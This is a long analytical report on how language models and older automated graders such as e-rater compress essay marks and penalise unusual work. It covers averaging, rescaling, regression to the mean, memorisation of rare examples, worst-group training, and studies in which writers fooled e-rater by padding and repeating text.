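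The figures above describe the models of early 2026, and newer models have appeared since. Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit also tested no version of Claude later than 4.6. If newer models track human judgements of quality more closely, they should compress marks less, other things being equal, so the figures may overstate the problem in the strongest models now available.

Smaller studies found errors in the same direction. *Grading the Graders* (Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of ChatGPT with eight instructors on 186 introductory psychology essays. Both versions were more lenient than the instructors on weak essays and stricter on strong ones. The newer version, GPT-4o, gave an average mark close to the instructors' average, so a check of averages would have missed most of the problem. Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education*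 (2026) reports the same pattern when two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays under four prompting conditions.

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (Lundgren, 2024), GPT-4 marked 60 master's essays in political science on a scale from 1 to 7. The human marks had a standard deviation of 1.47, while GPT-4's had one of 0.45 to 0.81, depending on the prompt. Even the widest spread, from a prompt with a marking grid, two reference papers and the expected distribution of grades, was little more than half the human spread. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is useful mainly as a sign of how early the pattern appeared.

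### Averaging, warnings and stretching

Combining several graders is a standard way to make marks more reliable. Corsi and colleagues tried four ways of combining the three models, and none reliably improved on the best single model. Their main combination, an average that gave more weight to the more accurate models, had a mean absolute error of 7.1 marks, compared with 7.2 to 7.4 for the individual models.

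Corsi and colleagues blame shared errors. All three models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Their errors also remained strongly correlated (0.74 to 0.78) after the researchers controlled for the human mark.

Some of these shared errors could come from the human marks, though. If a generous marker gave an ordinary essay a 75, three accurate graders would all appear to mark it too low. Controlling for the human mark doesn't remove this effect, because accurate graders would still agree with one another about quality that the human had misjudged. The study has only one human mark for each assignment, so it cannot separate shared mistakes by the models from mistakes by the marker.

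Averaging the graders' marks could not have removed the compression. The slope for an average of several graders is the average of their slopes. The mean of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.25 is 0.27, which is also the slope the researchers found for the combined mark. The compression would remain even if the graders' errors were completely independent, because averaging can cancel random errors around the line but cannot make the line steeper.

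Warning the models did not help either. One set of prompts told them that language models tend to compress marks and that they should use the full scale where the evidence justified it. No model became more accurate than when given the grade distribution alone, and Claude's average error rose by 0.2 marks. The warning also lowered Claude's and GPT's marks, which were already too low. The researchers tested only one wording, so another might do better, and they report the warning's effect on errors rather than on the slope.

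The remaining option is to stretch the model's marks. In the example with an R² of 0.64, multiplying every mark's distance from the mean by 1.25 restores the human standard deviation of 10, but raises the mean squared error from 36 to 40. QWK still improves from 0.78 to 0.80, because it is higher when the two sets of marks have a similar spread. Work that humans marked at 82 now gets 78 on average. Raising that average to 82 would take a multiplier of about 1.56, which would increase the mean squared error to 56.

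Stretching marks adds more error when the grader predicts human marks poorly, as it did here. To match the human spread, Corsi and colleagues had to stretch the combined marks by factors of 1.4 to 2.1. For Claude, adding 3.9 to every mark reduced the average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7 and raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46. Stretching the marks as well raised QWK to 0.49 but increased the average error to 7.6, worse than with no correction. An examination board that judged the correction by QWK alone would think it had worked.

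Sunkavalli's results on Brazilian essays were less discouraging. Linear rescaling had a typical error of 154 points, no worse than the 160 points for a simple shift. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of human marks did worse, at 178 points.

Rescaling also can't separate unusual good work from ordinary work that received the same mark, because it gives all essays with the same old mark the same new one. If a grader gives a 4 both to the driver's logbook and to a competent but ordinary essay, any rescaling that raises the logbook to a 6 also raises the ordinary essay to a 6.

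### Compression without training on the marks

The derivation assumes that training minimised squared error on marks like those in the test, but nobody had trained the three models this way on these universities' marks. A general language model learns mainly to predict text, and later training makes its answers more useful to people. This process doesn't guarantee that the model's mark will equal the expected human mark. Its marks could spread less widely than the derivation predicts, or more widely than the human marks.

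The choice of prompts did introduce a weaker form of the same pressure. Corsi and colleagues chose the prompt with the lowest RMSE for each model, and squared error favours marks near the middle when a grader predicts poorly. But they chose from only 27 prompts, which is far less pressure than training applies.

The machine marks do not seem to have been especially bunched together, given how poorly they predicted the human marks. The slope equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the machine marks' standard deviation to that of the human marks. The combined mark had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the human marks. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, a slope of 0.27 implies that the machine marks had about 0.58 of the human spread. A grader with the same correlation that minimised squared error would have only 0.47 of the human spread and a slope of 0.22.

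By this rough calculation, the models spread their marks a little more widely than the optimum given by the derivation. The larger problem was that they ranked the work differently from the human markers. Even if the models' marks had been spread exactly as widely as the human marks, their slope would have been only 0.47, and First-class work would still have lost several marks.

The evidence points to several partial explanations for the narrow spread. One is that a model may lack information about how a particular group of markers uses the scale. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested language models on three public collections of essays and found that machine marks spread less widely than human marks on nearly every trait. On the collection with a single overall mark from 1 to 6, the standard deviation for their best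 model, Llama 3.1 70B, was 0.72 when the prompt gave only the scale and 0.91 when the prompt described what each mark required, close to the human figure of 1.01.

On a collection with separate marks for six traits, however, the full rubric narrowed the spread of the same model's marks on every trait. For grammar, the standard deviation fell from 0.54 to 0.37, compared with 0.69 for humans. Kucia and colleagues suggest that long descriptions of many traits may interfere with one another, but did not test this.

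Marked examples show more directly how the scale is used locally. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a system in which language models debate an essay's mark after retrieving similar essays that humans have already marked. On essays where at least one human had given the lowest or highest possible mark for a trait, most of the improvement came from the examples, and debate without them helped only a little. The models in the study by Corsi and colleagues had no examples, so they may compress marks more than a system with a good local set would. However, the examples may not help much in marking a logbook if the set contains no logbooks.

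The way a model turns its uncertainty into one number could also matter. For example, a model might give a 40 per cent probability to a mark of 65, 30 per cent to 72 and 30 per cent to 78. The average weighted by probability is 71, but a model set to return its most likely answer would return 65. If the model usually gives the most common marks the highest probability, strong essays will tend to get those marks. This mechanism is possible but not established.

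Corsi and colleagues describe compression as a pull towards a learned prior, an expectation about typical marks that the model acquired before it saw the essay. The models' average marks, between 59.8 and 62.0, fit this description, but the study did not test where the pull came from. Lundgren mentions that GPT models tend to be polite or optimistic, which might explain generous marks for weak work but not low marks for strong work. The models' marks also followed measurable features of the prose more closely than human marks did, which could lower the marks of strong work that lacks those features.

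The tendency also appears outside essay marking. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines it in clinical scoring and cites several earlier studies in which language models avoided the ends of a rating scale.

### How much of the shortfall a second human would share

The claim that AI "underestimates brilliance" comes from the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, published in May 2026 to announce the three-university project's findings. It is a reasonable summary of the raw numbers, but those numbers are based on the assumption that each human mark is correct, and human markers make mistakes too.

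An essay can get a 75 because it is very good or because it is fairly good and met a generous marker. A group of essays marked at 75 will contain both. If a second person marks them without seeing the first mark, the lucky ones will tend to drop back and the group's average will fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When two human markers have the same mean μ and the same spread, and their marks correlate at r, the second marker's average for essays that the first marked at y is

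$$E[Y_2\mid Y_1=y]=\mu+r\,(y-\mu)$$

With a mean of 62 and a correlation of 0.7, a 75 becomes 62 + 0.7 × 13, or about 71. At a machine slope of 0.27, it becomes about 65.5. (This leaves out the models' general harshness, which took off roughly another two and a half marks.)

Published figures for the correlation vary widely. Corsi and colleagues cite a 1997 study of a British psychology degree, in which first and second markers' scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory units and sometimes lower on optional ones. They also cite a 1990 study of blind double marking in university examinations, which found correlations of 0.47 to 0.72. The table applies the formula to this range.

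| Second marker | Average for work first marked 75 | Average for work first marked 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Human, correlation 0.93 | 74.1 | 50.8 |
| Human, correlation 0.70 | 71.1 | 53.6 |
| Human, correlation 0.47 | 68.1 | 56.4 |
| Machine, slope 0.27 | 65.5 | 58.8 |

A second human would account for about 4 of the 9.5 marks that the machine takes off a 75 if the correlation is 0.7, and about 7 if it is 0.47. The machine compresses marks more than a second human would across the whole published range of correlations, but how much more depends heavily on the correlation, which the study did not measure.

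The same calculation affects what counts as a false low. If markers correlate at 0.7, then 71 is also the best estimate of a large panel's average mark for work that one marker gave 75. Against that estimate, the machine's shortfall is between 5 and 6 marks instead of 9.5.

The models' errors also suggest that machine marks crowd towards the middle. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, the human mark alone explained 62 to 69 per cent of the variance in those errors. Part of this is arithmetic, because the error is the machine mark minus the human mark. But if we replaced the machine with a second human whose marks had the same spread as the first's, the first human's mark would explain only 15 per cent of the variance in the differences if the two humans' marks correlated at 0.7, and about 27 per cent if they correlated at 0.47.

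None of this replaces a direct measurement. Each assignment in the study had a single moderated mark, which had been through the university's checking process. Such marks are probably more reliable than one person's first opinion. If so, a fresh marker would lower a 75 by less than the table suggests. The University of Cambridge also reports that the 761 assignments came from only 125 volunteers, who may not be typical of their classmates.

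Wetzler and colleagues partly avoided the problem by including a Bland–Altman analysis, which compares the gap between two marks with their average instead of with the human mark alone. If human and machine marks have the same spread, random error produces no trend in this analysis, so a trend is a sign that the spreads differ.

In his audit, Sunkavalli tested this more directly on four sets of American school essays in which two people had marked each essay independently. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first person's mark and compared the models' marks with the second person's. The second person's marks also regress towards the mean, so any extra crowding towards the middle in the models' marks is compression beyond the human level.

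On two of the four sets, all eleven models compressed their marks more than the second human did. From the weakest essays to the strongest, the typical model's marks fell relative to the second human's by 3.28 points on one of these sets, where the scale had a range of 12, and by 0.72 points on the other, where the range was 5. The third set showed no compression. On the fourth, which consisted of long narratives, models were relatively more generous to strong essays than the second human was. The best model's marks on that set also correlated more strongly with the first human's (0.69) than the second human's did (0.62).

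This is good evidence that language models do not always underrate the best work, and that the kind of writing and the marking scheme both matter. It also shows how misleading a single human mark can be. The Brazilian essays had only one human mark each, and the models appeared to score the strongest fifth 216 points too low out of 1,000 and the weakest fifth 62 points too high. Sunkavalli treats these figures as upper limits because regression to the mean inflates them.

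A machine mark may differ from the human average and still lie within the range of ordinary human disagreement. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) compares language models with several human markers per essay. For ninth-grade essays, the machine totals fell between the lowest and highest human totals more often than not, though the models did less well on twelfth-grade essays. A better test of the claim about brilliance would check how the models mark essays that many people had marked highly. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable kind of collection, with 961 French examination essays and at least nine markers for each.

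Even that test would concern excellent work in general, not unusual work. A secondary analysis by Corsi and colleagues suggests that the form of an assignment can affect its machine mark separately from its quality. At Manchester Metropolitan, the combined machine mark was 6.0 marks too low on research and laboratory reports but only 1.4 too low on coursework essays, and the difference remained after adjustment for the human mark. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and such reports were not unusual at Manchester, where they made up about a quarter of the assignments. But a grader that marks down a common form by several marks could do the same to a rare one, where the error would have much less effect on the average.

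## What a grader learns from kinds of work it has rarely seen

Training that minimises average error tends to fit common kinds of work at the expense of rare ones. Suppose, for example, that in 98 per cent of essays, quality rises with average sentence length because stronger writers write longer sentences. The other 2 per cent are deliberately terse, like the driver's logbook, and the best of them have the shortest sentences. Let x be average sentence length and y the human mark, both in standard deviations from the mean. The common essays follow y = x and the rare ones follow y = −x.

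Suppose the grader can only multiply sentence length by a single number, w. If x has the same spread in both groups, the mean squared error is

$$0.98\,(1-w)^2+0.02\,(1+w)^2$$

which is smallest at w = 0.96. The error is then 0.04², or 0.0016, on the common essays and 1.96², or 3.84, on the rare ones. Across all essays, machine and human marks correlate at 0.96, which is better than two human markers usually manage. Yet a terse essay that deserves a mark two standard deviations above average gets one almost two standard deviations below it.

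More essays in the same proportions would leave the slope at 0.96. No single line can mark both groups well. The only slope that is equally accurate for both is zero, which gives every essay the average mark and raises the overall error from 0.08 to 1.

### Learning a separate rule

If the grader can recognise the terse essays and give them their own slope, the conflict disappears, and with enough data training finds slopes of 1 and −1. But the second slope can be estimated only from the rare terse essays, and human marks contain chance error. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.6, the estimated slope has a standard error of roughly 0.6/√n, where n is the number of terse essays, which gives 0.13 for 20 essays and 0.42 for two.

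Twenty essays are therefore plenty for estimating one slope. But Page's grader had thirty features, and any of them might count differently in a logbook. If the grader had to learn thirty weights from twenty logbooks, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the marks exactly, and most would predict the next logbook's mark badly.

Tosh and Hsu prove a general guarantee for this situation. Given a list of groups, a learner can come close to the best available rule for every group at once. With high probability, its extra error on group g is at most of the order of

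$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal H|\,|\mathcal G|)}{\#_n(g)}}$$

where |H| is the number of candidate rules, |G| the number of groups and #ₙ(g) the number of training examples from group g. This is nearly as good as training a separate grader for each group, but it is no better, so the guarantee gives logbooks no credit for the thousands of ordinary essays beside them. In practice, some of what a grader learns from ordinary essays should carry over, since relevance and sound reasoning count in a logbook too. Only tests can show how much.

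### Kinds of work that appear once or never

A large collection of essays may contain many rare kinds of work, some represented by a single essay. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) analyses what a learner should do with such examples. In its model, the data are a mixture of subgroups with a long-tailed distribution, in which a few subgroups are common and a great many are rare. The learner cannot predict the right label for a subgroup until it has seen an example from it.

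Suppose a training set of n examples contains one essay written as a logbook. Logbooks might make up about 1/n of all essays, in which case more will probably turn up and the example is worth learning from, or they might be so rare that the grader will never see another. One example is not enough to tell which is true. The example may also be mislabelled, and *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, points out that training data give no statistical means of telling a mislabelled example from a useful example of a rare group.

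Feldman proves that a learner in this position has to memorise such examples, including the useless ones, to get close to the best possible accuracy. He defines the memorisation of example i as

$$\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

In his numerical illustration, a learner sees 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups, and the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one from their subgroup. If the learner fits none of these, its error rate rises by about 7 percentage points. Techniques that limit memorisation, such as penalising complex models or compressing them, can therefore harm rare groups most.

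In the same illustration, with ten equally common labels, even the best possible learner has an error rate of about 15 per cent. By a standard estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next case comes from an unseen subgroup is about the share of examples that are the only one from their subgroup, here 17 per cent. The learner can only guess on those cases, and it guesses wrong nine times in ten. Since 0.17 × 0.9 is about 0.15, nearly all the unavoidable error falls on kinds of work absent from its training examples.

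Graders differ in how much they can learn from one example. A regression like e-rater has only eleven weights, too few to memorise a single logbook, and adding one to thousands of training essays would barely change its marks. A neural network can memorise one, so training it on a logbook marked 6 could raise the mark it gives the next logbook. If that 6 was one generous marker's mistake, the network could repeat it.

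Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They trained 2,000 networks on random samples of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with each sample containing 70 per cent of the training images. They gave each image a memorisation score, which measures how much more often networks labelled it correctly when they had trained on it than when they had not. About 32 per cent of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random.

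They also looked for memorised training images that raised accuracy on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found them for 1,462 test images, or 2.9 per cent of the test set, and 1,298 of these depended on just one training image. In most pairs the two images looked alike. A single example can therefore matter a great deal, though in this test that was true for only a small share of test images.

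The evidence is thinner for text. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites its results as support. The survey also warns that memorising can be harmful when many labels are wrong, which matters for essays because human markers often disagree.

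Feldman assumes that a learner knows nothing about an unseen subgroup, which is probably too pessimistic for essays. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can help a learner with new combinations of their features. A grader that had learned from one diary and one argument built on figures might do better on the logbook, which combines the two.

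### Rare or simply hard

A grader may also do badly on a subgroup because the work is hard to judge. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) separates this from rarity, defining a task's inherent hardness as the lowest error that any available model could reach on the subgroup it serves worst. If good and bad logbooks look identical in every feature that a grader measures, no training method will teach it to tell them apart. When the problem is rarity, a good rule exists, but training to minimize average error does not find it.

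Their example of imbalance uses two features and two classes, positive and negative. Most positive cases lie near the point (4, 4), and a rare group lies near (−4, 2). The negative cases follow the same pattern with the signs reversed. A classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and calls the case positive if the total is above zero. Equal weights of 1 give the common positive cases a total of 8 but the rare ones −2, so the rare ones are misclassified. Weights of −1 and 4 give both groups a total of 12 and classify everything correctly. Ordinary training still ends up near equal weights, because these keep the common cases furthest from the dividing line and the rare cases hardly affect the average.

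Sohoni and colleagues construct an example in which ordinary training achieves only O(α) accuracy on a rare group, where α is the group's share of the data, so accuracy approaches zero as α does. Training that minimises the worst group's error reaches 1 − O(α), which approaches 100 per cent. The example uses a linear classifier, a limit on the size of the weights, and groups that become more tightly clustered as α shrinks. It proves that ordinary training can fail completely on a group that a simple rule would handle, but not how often this happens to real graders.

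The damage here comes from the rare group's small share of the data, so even a million rare cases would not help if they were still a tiny fraction of the total. In Feldman's model and the case of the thirty weights, the problem is that there are too few rare examples. Giving the existing examples more weight addresses a low share, but a low number calls for finding more examples.

Agreement between human markers is a rough test of whether answers are inherently hard to mark. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of short-answer grading, examines a reading question that asks pupils to name one trait of a character and support it with a detail from the story. Human markers reached an agreement of 0.968, the best specialised model 0.734 and GPT-4 0.495. People could mark the answers consistently, so the difficulty lay with the machine graders. GPT-4 is an old model, but the specialised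 model also fell well short of the human markers.

### Tests on new questions and new answers

Examination boards change their questions often, so building a separate grader for each question is impractical, as Wilkens and colleagues note. Researchers have therefore tested how well graders score answers to questions that were not in their training data. These tests are the closest large-scale evidence of how graders handle unfamiliar work.

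*ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) used 16,572 short answers by German pupils to 112 science and mathematics questions. The study kept 22 questions out of training and compared results on these with results on new answers to questions seen in training. The table gives the best score in each setting, measured by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts every level of mark equally, however few answers receive it. The last column shows scores for GPT-5-mini, which had the rubric, the question and a sample solution but no marked answers.

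| What the grader judges | Trained grader, familiar questions | Trained grader, new questions | GPT-5-mini, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall correctness | 76.7 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Use of scientific concepts | 72.5 | 60.0 | 59.9 |
| Scientific skills, such as reasoning | 71.8 | 65.4 | 59.5 |

The trained graders lost between 6 and 13 points on new questions. Part of the loss may be because the new questions were harder, since the 22 were drawn at random and only two were in physics. When judging the use of concepts in answers to new questions, graders trained on thousands of marked answers did almost no better than a language model without that training.

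Much of the accuracy that carried over to new questions came from the written marking criteria. GPT-5-mini scored 43.3 for overall correctness on new questions when it received only the names of the levels, and 64.0 when it also received a description of each level. *Automated Scoring of a German Written Elicited Imitation Test* (2025) offers similar evidence. It compared a grader built from hand-written rules with a trained neural network. Their overall agreement with human markers was nearly equal, but the rule-based grader did better on sentences absent from training.

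Trained graders can still do well on new questions. IWM (2026), a German research institute, reports that its team won both the unseen-answers and the unseen-questions categories of an international contest in marking short answers. Its system combined training on marked answers with other methods.

Results for essays are more encouraging. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* used a language model trained on 480 essays that learners of English wrote in answer to two questions. On 12,100 essays answering eight new questions, the model's QWK was 0.70 overall and between 0.68 and 0.73 on each question. It did no better on questions whose topics resembled those in training. Wilkens and colleagues cite a much worse result from 2018, in which a grader's QWK fell by 0.225 when it was not trained for the particular question.

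This study also offers evidence against a simple link between rarity and error. It compared the model's marks for writers with 11 first languages, among essays that human markers had placed in the same band (low, medium or high). Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of the training essays (56 and 52), but the model marked Korean speakers 0.34 standard deviations below the average for their band and Spanish speakers 0.11 above it. Italian, Telugu and Turkish speakers had the fewest training essays, with five to nine per group, yet their marks were only 0.01 to 0.10 standard deviations from the average, among the smallest gaps in the study. The bands are broad, so some of the gaps may reflect real differences in quality.

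All of these essays were conventional arguments. A logbook presents the opposite problem because it answers a familiar question in an unfamiliar form. Researchers usually test an essay grader by training it on all but one of the questions in a collection and testing it on the one left out. *ICLE++* (2026) objects that a grader tested on stories may have trained partly on persuasive essays and on essays about a source text, which have different rubrics. A poor result could then come from the mix of forms or the mix of rubrics. To isolate the effect of form, researchers would have to keep the question and rubric fixed and exclude all essays in a particular form, such as letters or diaries, from training.

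### Changing the training

The simplest remedy, reweighting, counts each error on a rare essay several times. In the opening example, counting each terse essay 49 times gives the two groups equal influence. If the grader has only one slope, the best slope becomes zero and every essay gets the average mark. In the example by Sohoni and colleagues, reweighting produces a rule that classifies both groups correctly. Reweighting therefore works when the grader can represent a rule that suits both groups. Otherwise, it only moves error from one group to the other. If a human marked a rare essay wrongly, reweighting also multiplies the effect of that mistake.

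**Minimising the worst group's error.** Instead of using fixed weights, this method repeatedly measures the average error in each group, gives more weight to whichever group is doing worst, and adjusts the model. It aims to solve

$$\min_f\;\max_c\;\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\,\in\,c}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

where ℓ is the error on one example and n_c the number of training examples in group c. The method needs a group label for every training example. Sohoni and colleagues also tested a version that guesses the groups. It trains an ordinary model, clusters the examples by how that model represents them internally, and treats the clusters as groups.

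They tried both versions on images. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for skin lesions, where it shows AUC. Overall performance is in brackets.

| Task and weakest group | Ordinary training | Worst-group training, guessed groups | Worst-group training, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour: blond men | 40.3 (95.7) | 53.7 (94.6) | 89.3 (92.8) |
| Handwritten digits, most 8s removed: worst digit | 93.9 (98.7) | 95.7 (98.1) | 96.8 (98.0) |
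| Skin lesions: benign cases that needed a biopsy | 0.875 (0.957) | 0.876 (0.927) | 0.875 (0.933) |

Blond men made up 6 per cent of the blond faces. Using true group labels more than doubled accuracy on them but lowered overall accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. Guessed groups helped much less, because blond men were only about 14 per cent of the cluster that best matched them. When the researchers clustered the faces with a general-purpose image model instead, blond men made up about 93 per cent of the matching cluster and accuracy on them rose to 87.3 per cent. This method gave worse results than the original clustering on the other tasks, so an examination board could not assume that a general language model would pick out the right groups of essays.

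Worst-group training did not improve performance on the skin lesions that needed a biopsy, even with true labels, and overall performance fell. Doctors had also found these lesions harder to classify, so it is plausible that they are inherently hard. Similarly, a board that applied the method to a kind of essay on which its own markers disagree could make its other marks less accurate without improving the marks for that kind.

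None of these experiments involved essays, and their rare groups had more examples than the number of logbooks a board could expect. Worst-group training also cannot supply information that the training examples lack. A flexible network can fit three logbooks perfectly, and because their training error is then zero, the method gives them no further weight, even if the network would mark a fourth badly.

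Training a grader on more marked work directly addresses the shortage of examples. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) trained five small open models on about 3,900 marked answers from two computer-science examinations. The models then graded those examinations at least as well as a human grader.

In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) varied the number of marked examples available to a grader. Graders judged Israeli pupils' biology answers against ten criteria, and the researchers counted the judgements that differed from an expert's. One question asked how carbon monoxide from smoking impairs exercise. For answers to this question that met five criteria, GPT-4o differed from the expert on 3.5 criteria with two marked examples per criterion and on 2.4 with ten. A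 smaller language model trained on answers from 669 pupils differed on 1.1, and a second human on 0.1.

On fully correct answers to the same question, GPT-4o differed on only 0.1 criteria, even with two examples. This reverses the shortfall for excellent essays, probably because the best answers to a factual question resemble one another. Earlier work by the same group found that answers became more varied as they became less correct. Here the excellent answers were typical, while the partly correct ones were more varied and harder to mark. Each level had only about a dozen test answers, but the GPT models showed the same broad pattern on both questions.

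A board that commissioned logbooks for training would need weak ones as well as good ones, because a grader trained only on excellent logbooks can learn to give a 6 to anything with dated entries. A language model could write hundreds more cheaply, but people would still have to mark them. If the generated logbooks were too similar, the grader might learn to mark only that style.

Commissioning training essays helps only with forms that somebody has already thought of. When a pupil invents a new form, the mark depends on whichever features the work shares with the training essays, and those features may have little to do with how good the work is.

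## When the grader rewards stand-ins for quality

A grader gives weight to proxy features such as essay length because they usually correlate with quality in ordinary essays. It then applies the same weights to an essay like the driver's logbook, which makes a strong argument in few words and short sentences.

### How a stand-in earns its weight

The simplest example is a grader that only counts words. Kucia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between length and human marks in ASAP 2.0, a public collection of 24,728 essays by American school pupils. Let q be the mark that an essay deserves and x its length, both in standard deviations from the average, and let r be the correlation between them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is rx, so the essay's shortfall is

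$$q-rx=(1-r^2)\,q+r\,(rq-x)$$

The first term is compression, which affects every essay of that quality. The second term is the penalty, which depends on how much shorter this essay is than rq, the average length of essays of that quality.

Suppose the logbook deserves a mark two standard deviations above average but is one standard deviation shorter than average. The word counter scores it 0.71 standard deviations below average, which is 2.71 lower than it deserves. Compression accounts for 0.99 of this shortfall, and the logbook's unusual brevity accounts for the other 1.72. A conventional essay of the same quality, with a length typical for that quality, would lose only the 0.99. Most real graders use many features, and each can add its own penalty.

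The word counter would still do well in a standard evaluation. If its developers rescaled its marks to match the average and spread of the human marks, its QWK would also be about 0.71, just above the 0.70 that ETS required. Attali and Burstein (2006) acknowledge in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that a grader based on length alone can agree with human markers almost as well as humans agree with one another, yet is clearly not valid.

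At least one commercial grader came close to this. In *ACCUPLACER's Essay-Scoring Technology*, Jones studied WritePlacer Plus, a program that American colleges used to place new students in writing courses. Across 221 randomly selected essays from Seton Hall University, length explained 85 per cent of the variance in the program's marks. When Jones padded a concise 176-word essay with empty phrases until it reached 276 words, its mark rose from 6 to 8 on a scale from 2 to 12. Most colleges set the pass mark at 8 or 9. Jones and a colleague would have passed some essays that the program had failed with a 7. Jones attributes these failures to the program's inability to tell concise writing from bloated writing.

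The order of ideas hardly affected the score either. Jones thought one essay that scored an 8 was better than the others with that score because each sentence built on the one before. When Jones put its sentences in random order, the program gave it an 8 again.

Yet Jones and two other readers agreed exactly with the program on 103 of 138 essays and differed by more than one mark on only two. They had read the essays in groups sorted by the program's marks, which probably raised their agreement.

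### What e-rater measures

Attali and Burstein describe ten features in the 2006 version of e-rater. Several would count against the logbook, whatever the quality of its argument.

| Feature | How e-rater calculates it | Likely effect on the logbook |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style (four features) | Number of errors plus one, divided by the number of words | A worse rate because the text is short |
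| Organisation | Distance from a five-paragraph plan | No thesis and perhaps no recognisable introduction or conclusion |
| Development | Average length of the essay's parts | Short entries |
| Vocabulary level | How rare the words are | Plain words |
| Word length | Average number of letters | Short words |
| Match with past essays (two features) | Similarity to the words in essays with each mark | Words that few other pupils used |

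The error rates slightly penalise short essays. Many essays have no errors of a given type, so Attali and Burstein add one to every count before taking logarithms. An error-free essay of 200 words therefore has a rate of 1 in 200, twice that of an error-free essay of 400 words. The program that supplies the style feature also flags very short sentences and repeated words. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a statement from the American association of English teachers, lists effective repetition among the merits machines do not recognise, along with irony, innovative style and different forms of organisation.

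The organisation feature checks for an introduction, three paragraphs that each have a main point and a supporting idea, and a conclusion. Missing parts lower the score, while main points beyond the third add nothing. Attali and Burstein designed the feature for persuasive and informative essays, which usually follow this plan. Organisation had the largest average weight of the ten features, about a quarter of the total, so a writer who organises an argument differently could score much lower.

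For the last two features, e-rater compares an essay's vocabulary with that of past essays on the same question. It gives each word i in the essay the weight

$$W_i=\frac{F_i}{F_{\max}}\,\log\frac{N}{N_i}$$

where F_i is the number of times the word appears in the essay, F_max is the count for the essay's most frequent word, N is the number of past essays and N_i is the number that contain the word. Words that appear in nearly every essay therefore count for almost nothing. E-rater builds a similar list of weights from all the past essays at each mark from 1 to 6. It then calculates the cosine between the new essay's list and each of the six, which is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions and 0 if the lists share no words. One feature is the mark whose essays are most similar, and the other is the similarity to the top-marked essays.

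The method assumes that "good essays will resemble each other in their word choice", which is often true. On the question about closing the main street, past essays that scored 6 might discuss pollution, pedestrians and retail, while the driver writes about kerbs, parcels and detours. A word that appears in no past essay cannot raise any of the six similarities, however apt it is.

These two features carried only 15 per cent of the total weight on average. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani (2010), in *Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, found that the features added little on the GRE too. E-rater's correlation with a human marker was 0.79 with them and 0.76 without on argument questions, and 0.80 and 0.79 on issue questions. This shows only that matching words adds little to the prediction, not that content had little influence on the human marks, as the researchers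 concluded. A marker who checks whether the driver's figures support the driver's change of mind is judging content that comparing vocabulary cannot measure.

### Stumping e-rater

ETS invited 27 writers to exploit these weaknesses in a study by Powers, Burstein and colleagues, *Stumping E-Rater* (2001). The writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. They received a description of e-rater's methods, including the cue words it looked for. Each writer got two of four GRE questions and was asked to write two essays per question, one that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low, and to explain why each essay should work.

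The writers produced 63 essays. Two trained readers marked each one from 1 to 6 on the usual GRE criteria, or 0 if it was off topic. The readers knew the general purpose of the study but not what each writer intended. The researchers compared e-rater's mark with the average of the two human marks. The table covers the 54 essays that came with a prediction.

| | Aimed at a false high | Aimed at a false low |
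|---|---|---|
| Essays | 30 | 24 |
| E-rater erred in the predicted direction | 26 (87%) | 10 (42%) |
| By at least one mark | 20 | 6 |
| By at least two marks | 8 | 3 |

The largest false highs came from pasting in the same paragraphs several times, or from repeating a paragraph with a few words changed and the sentences rearranged. Rambling and faulty logic also got past e-rater when the essay contained relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. (The nonsense essays that Perelman, in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, generated by computer exploit the same error.)

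The two human readers' marks for these essays correlated at 0.82, while e-rater's correlated at 0.42 with the first reader's and 0.37 with the second's. The readers were within one mark of each other on 92 per cent of essays, and e-rater was within one mark of a reader on about 65 per cent. On the ordinary GRE essays that Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani studied, two readers' marks correlated at 0.74 to 0.79, and a later version of e-rater did about as well. People therefore seem to have marked the contrived essays at least as consistently as usual, but e-rater's correlation with them was about half its usual level.

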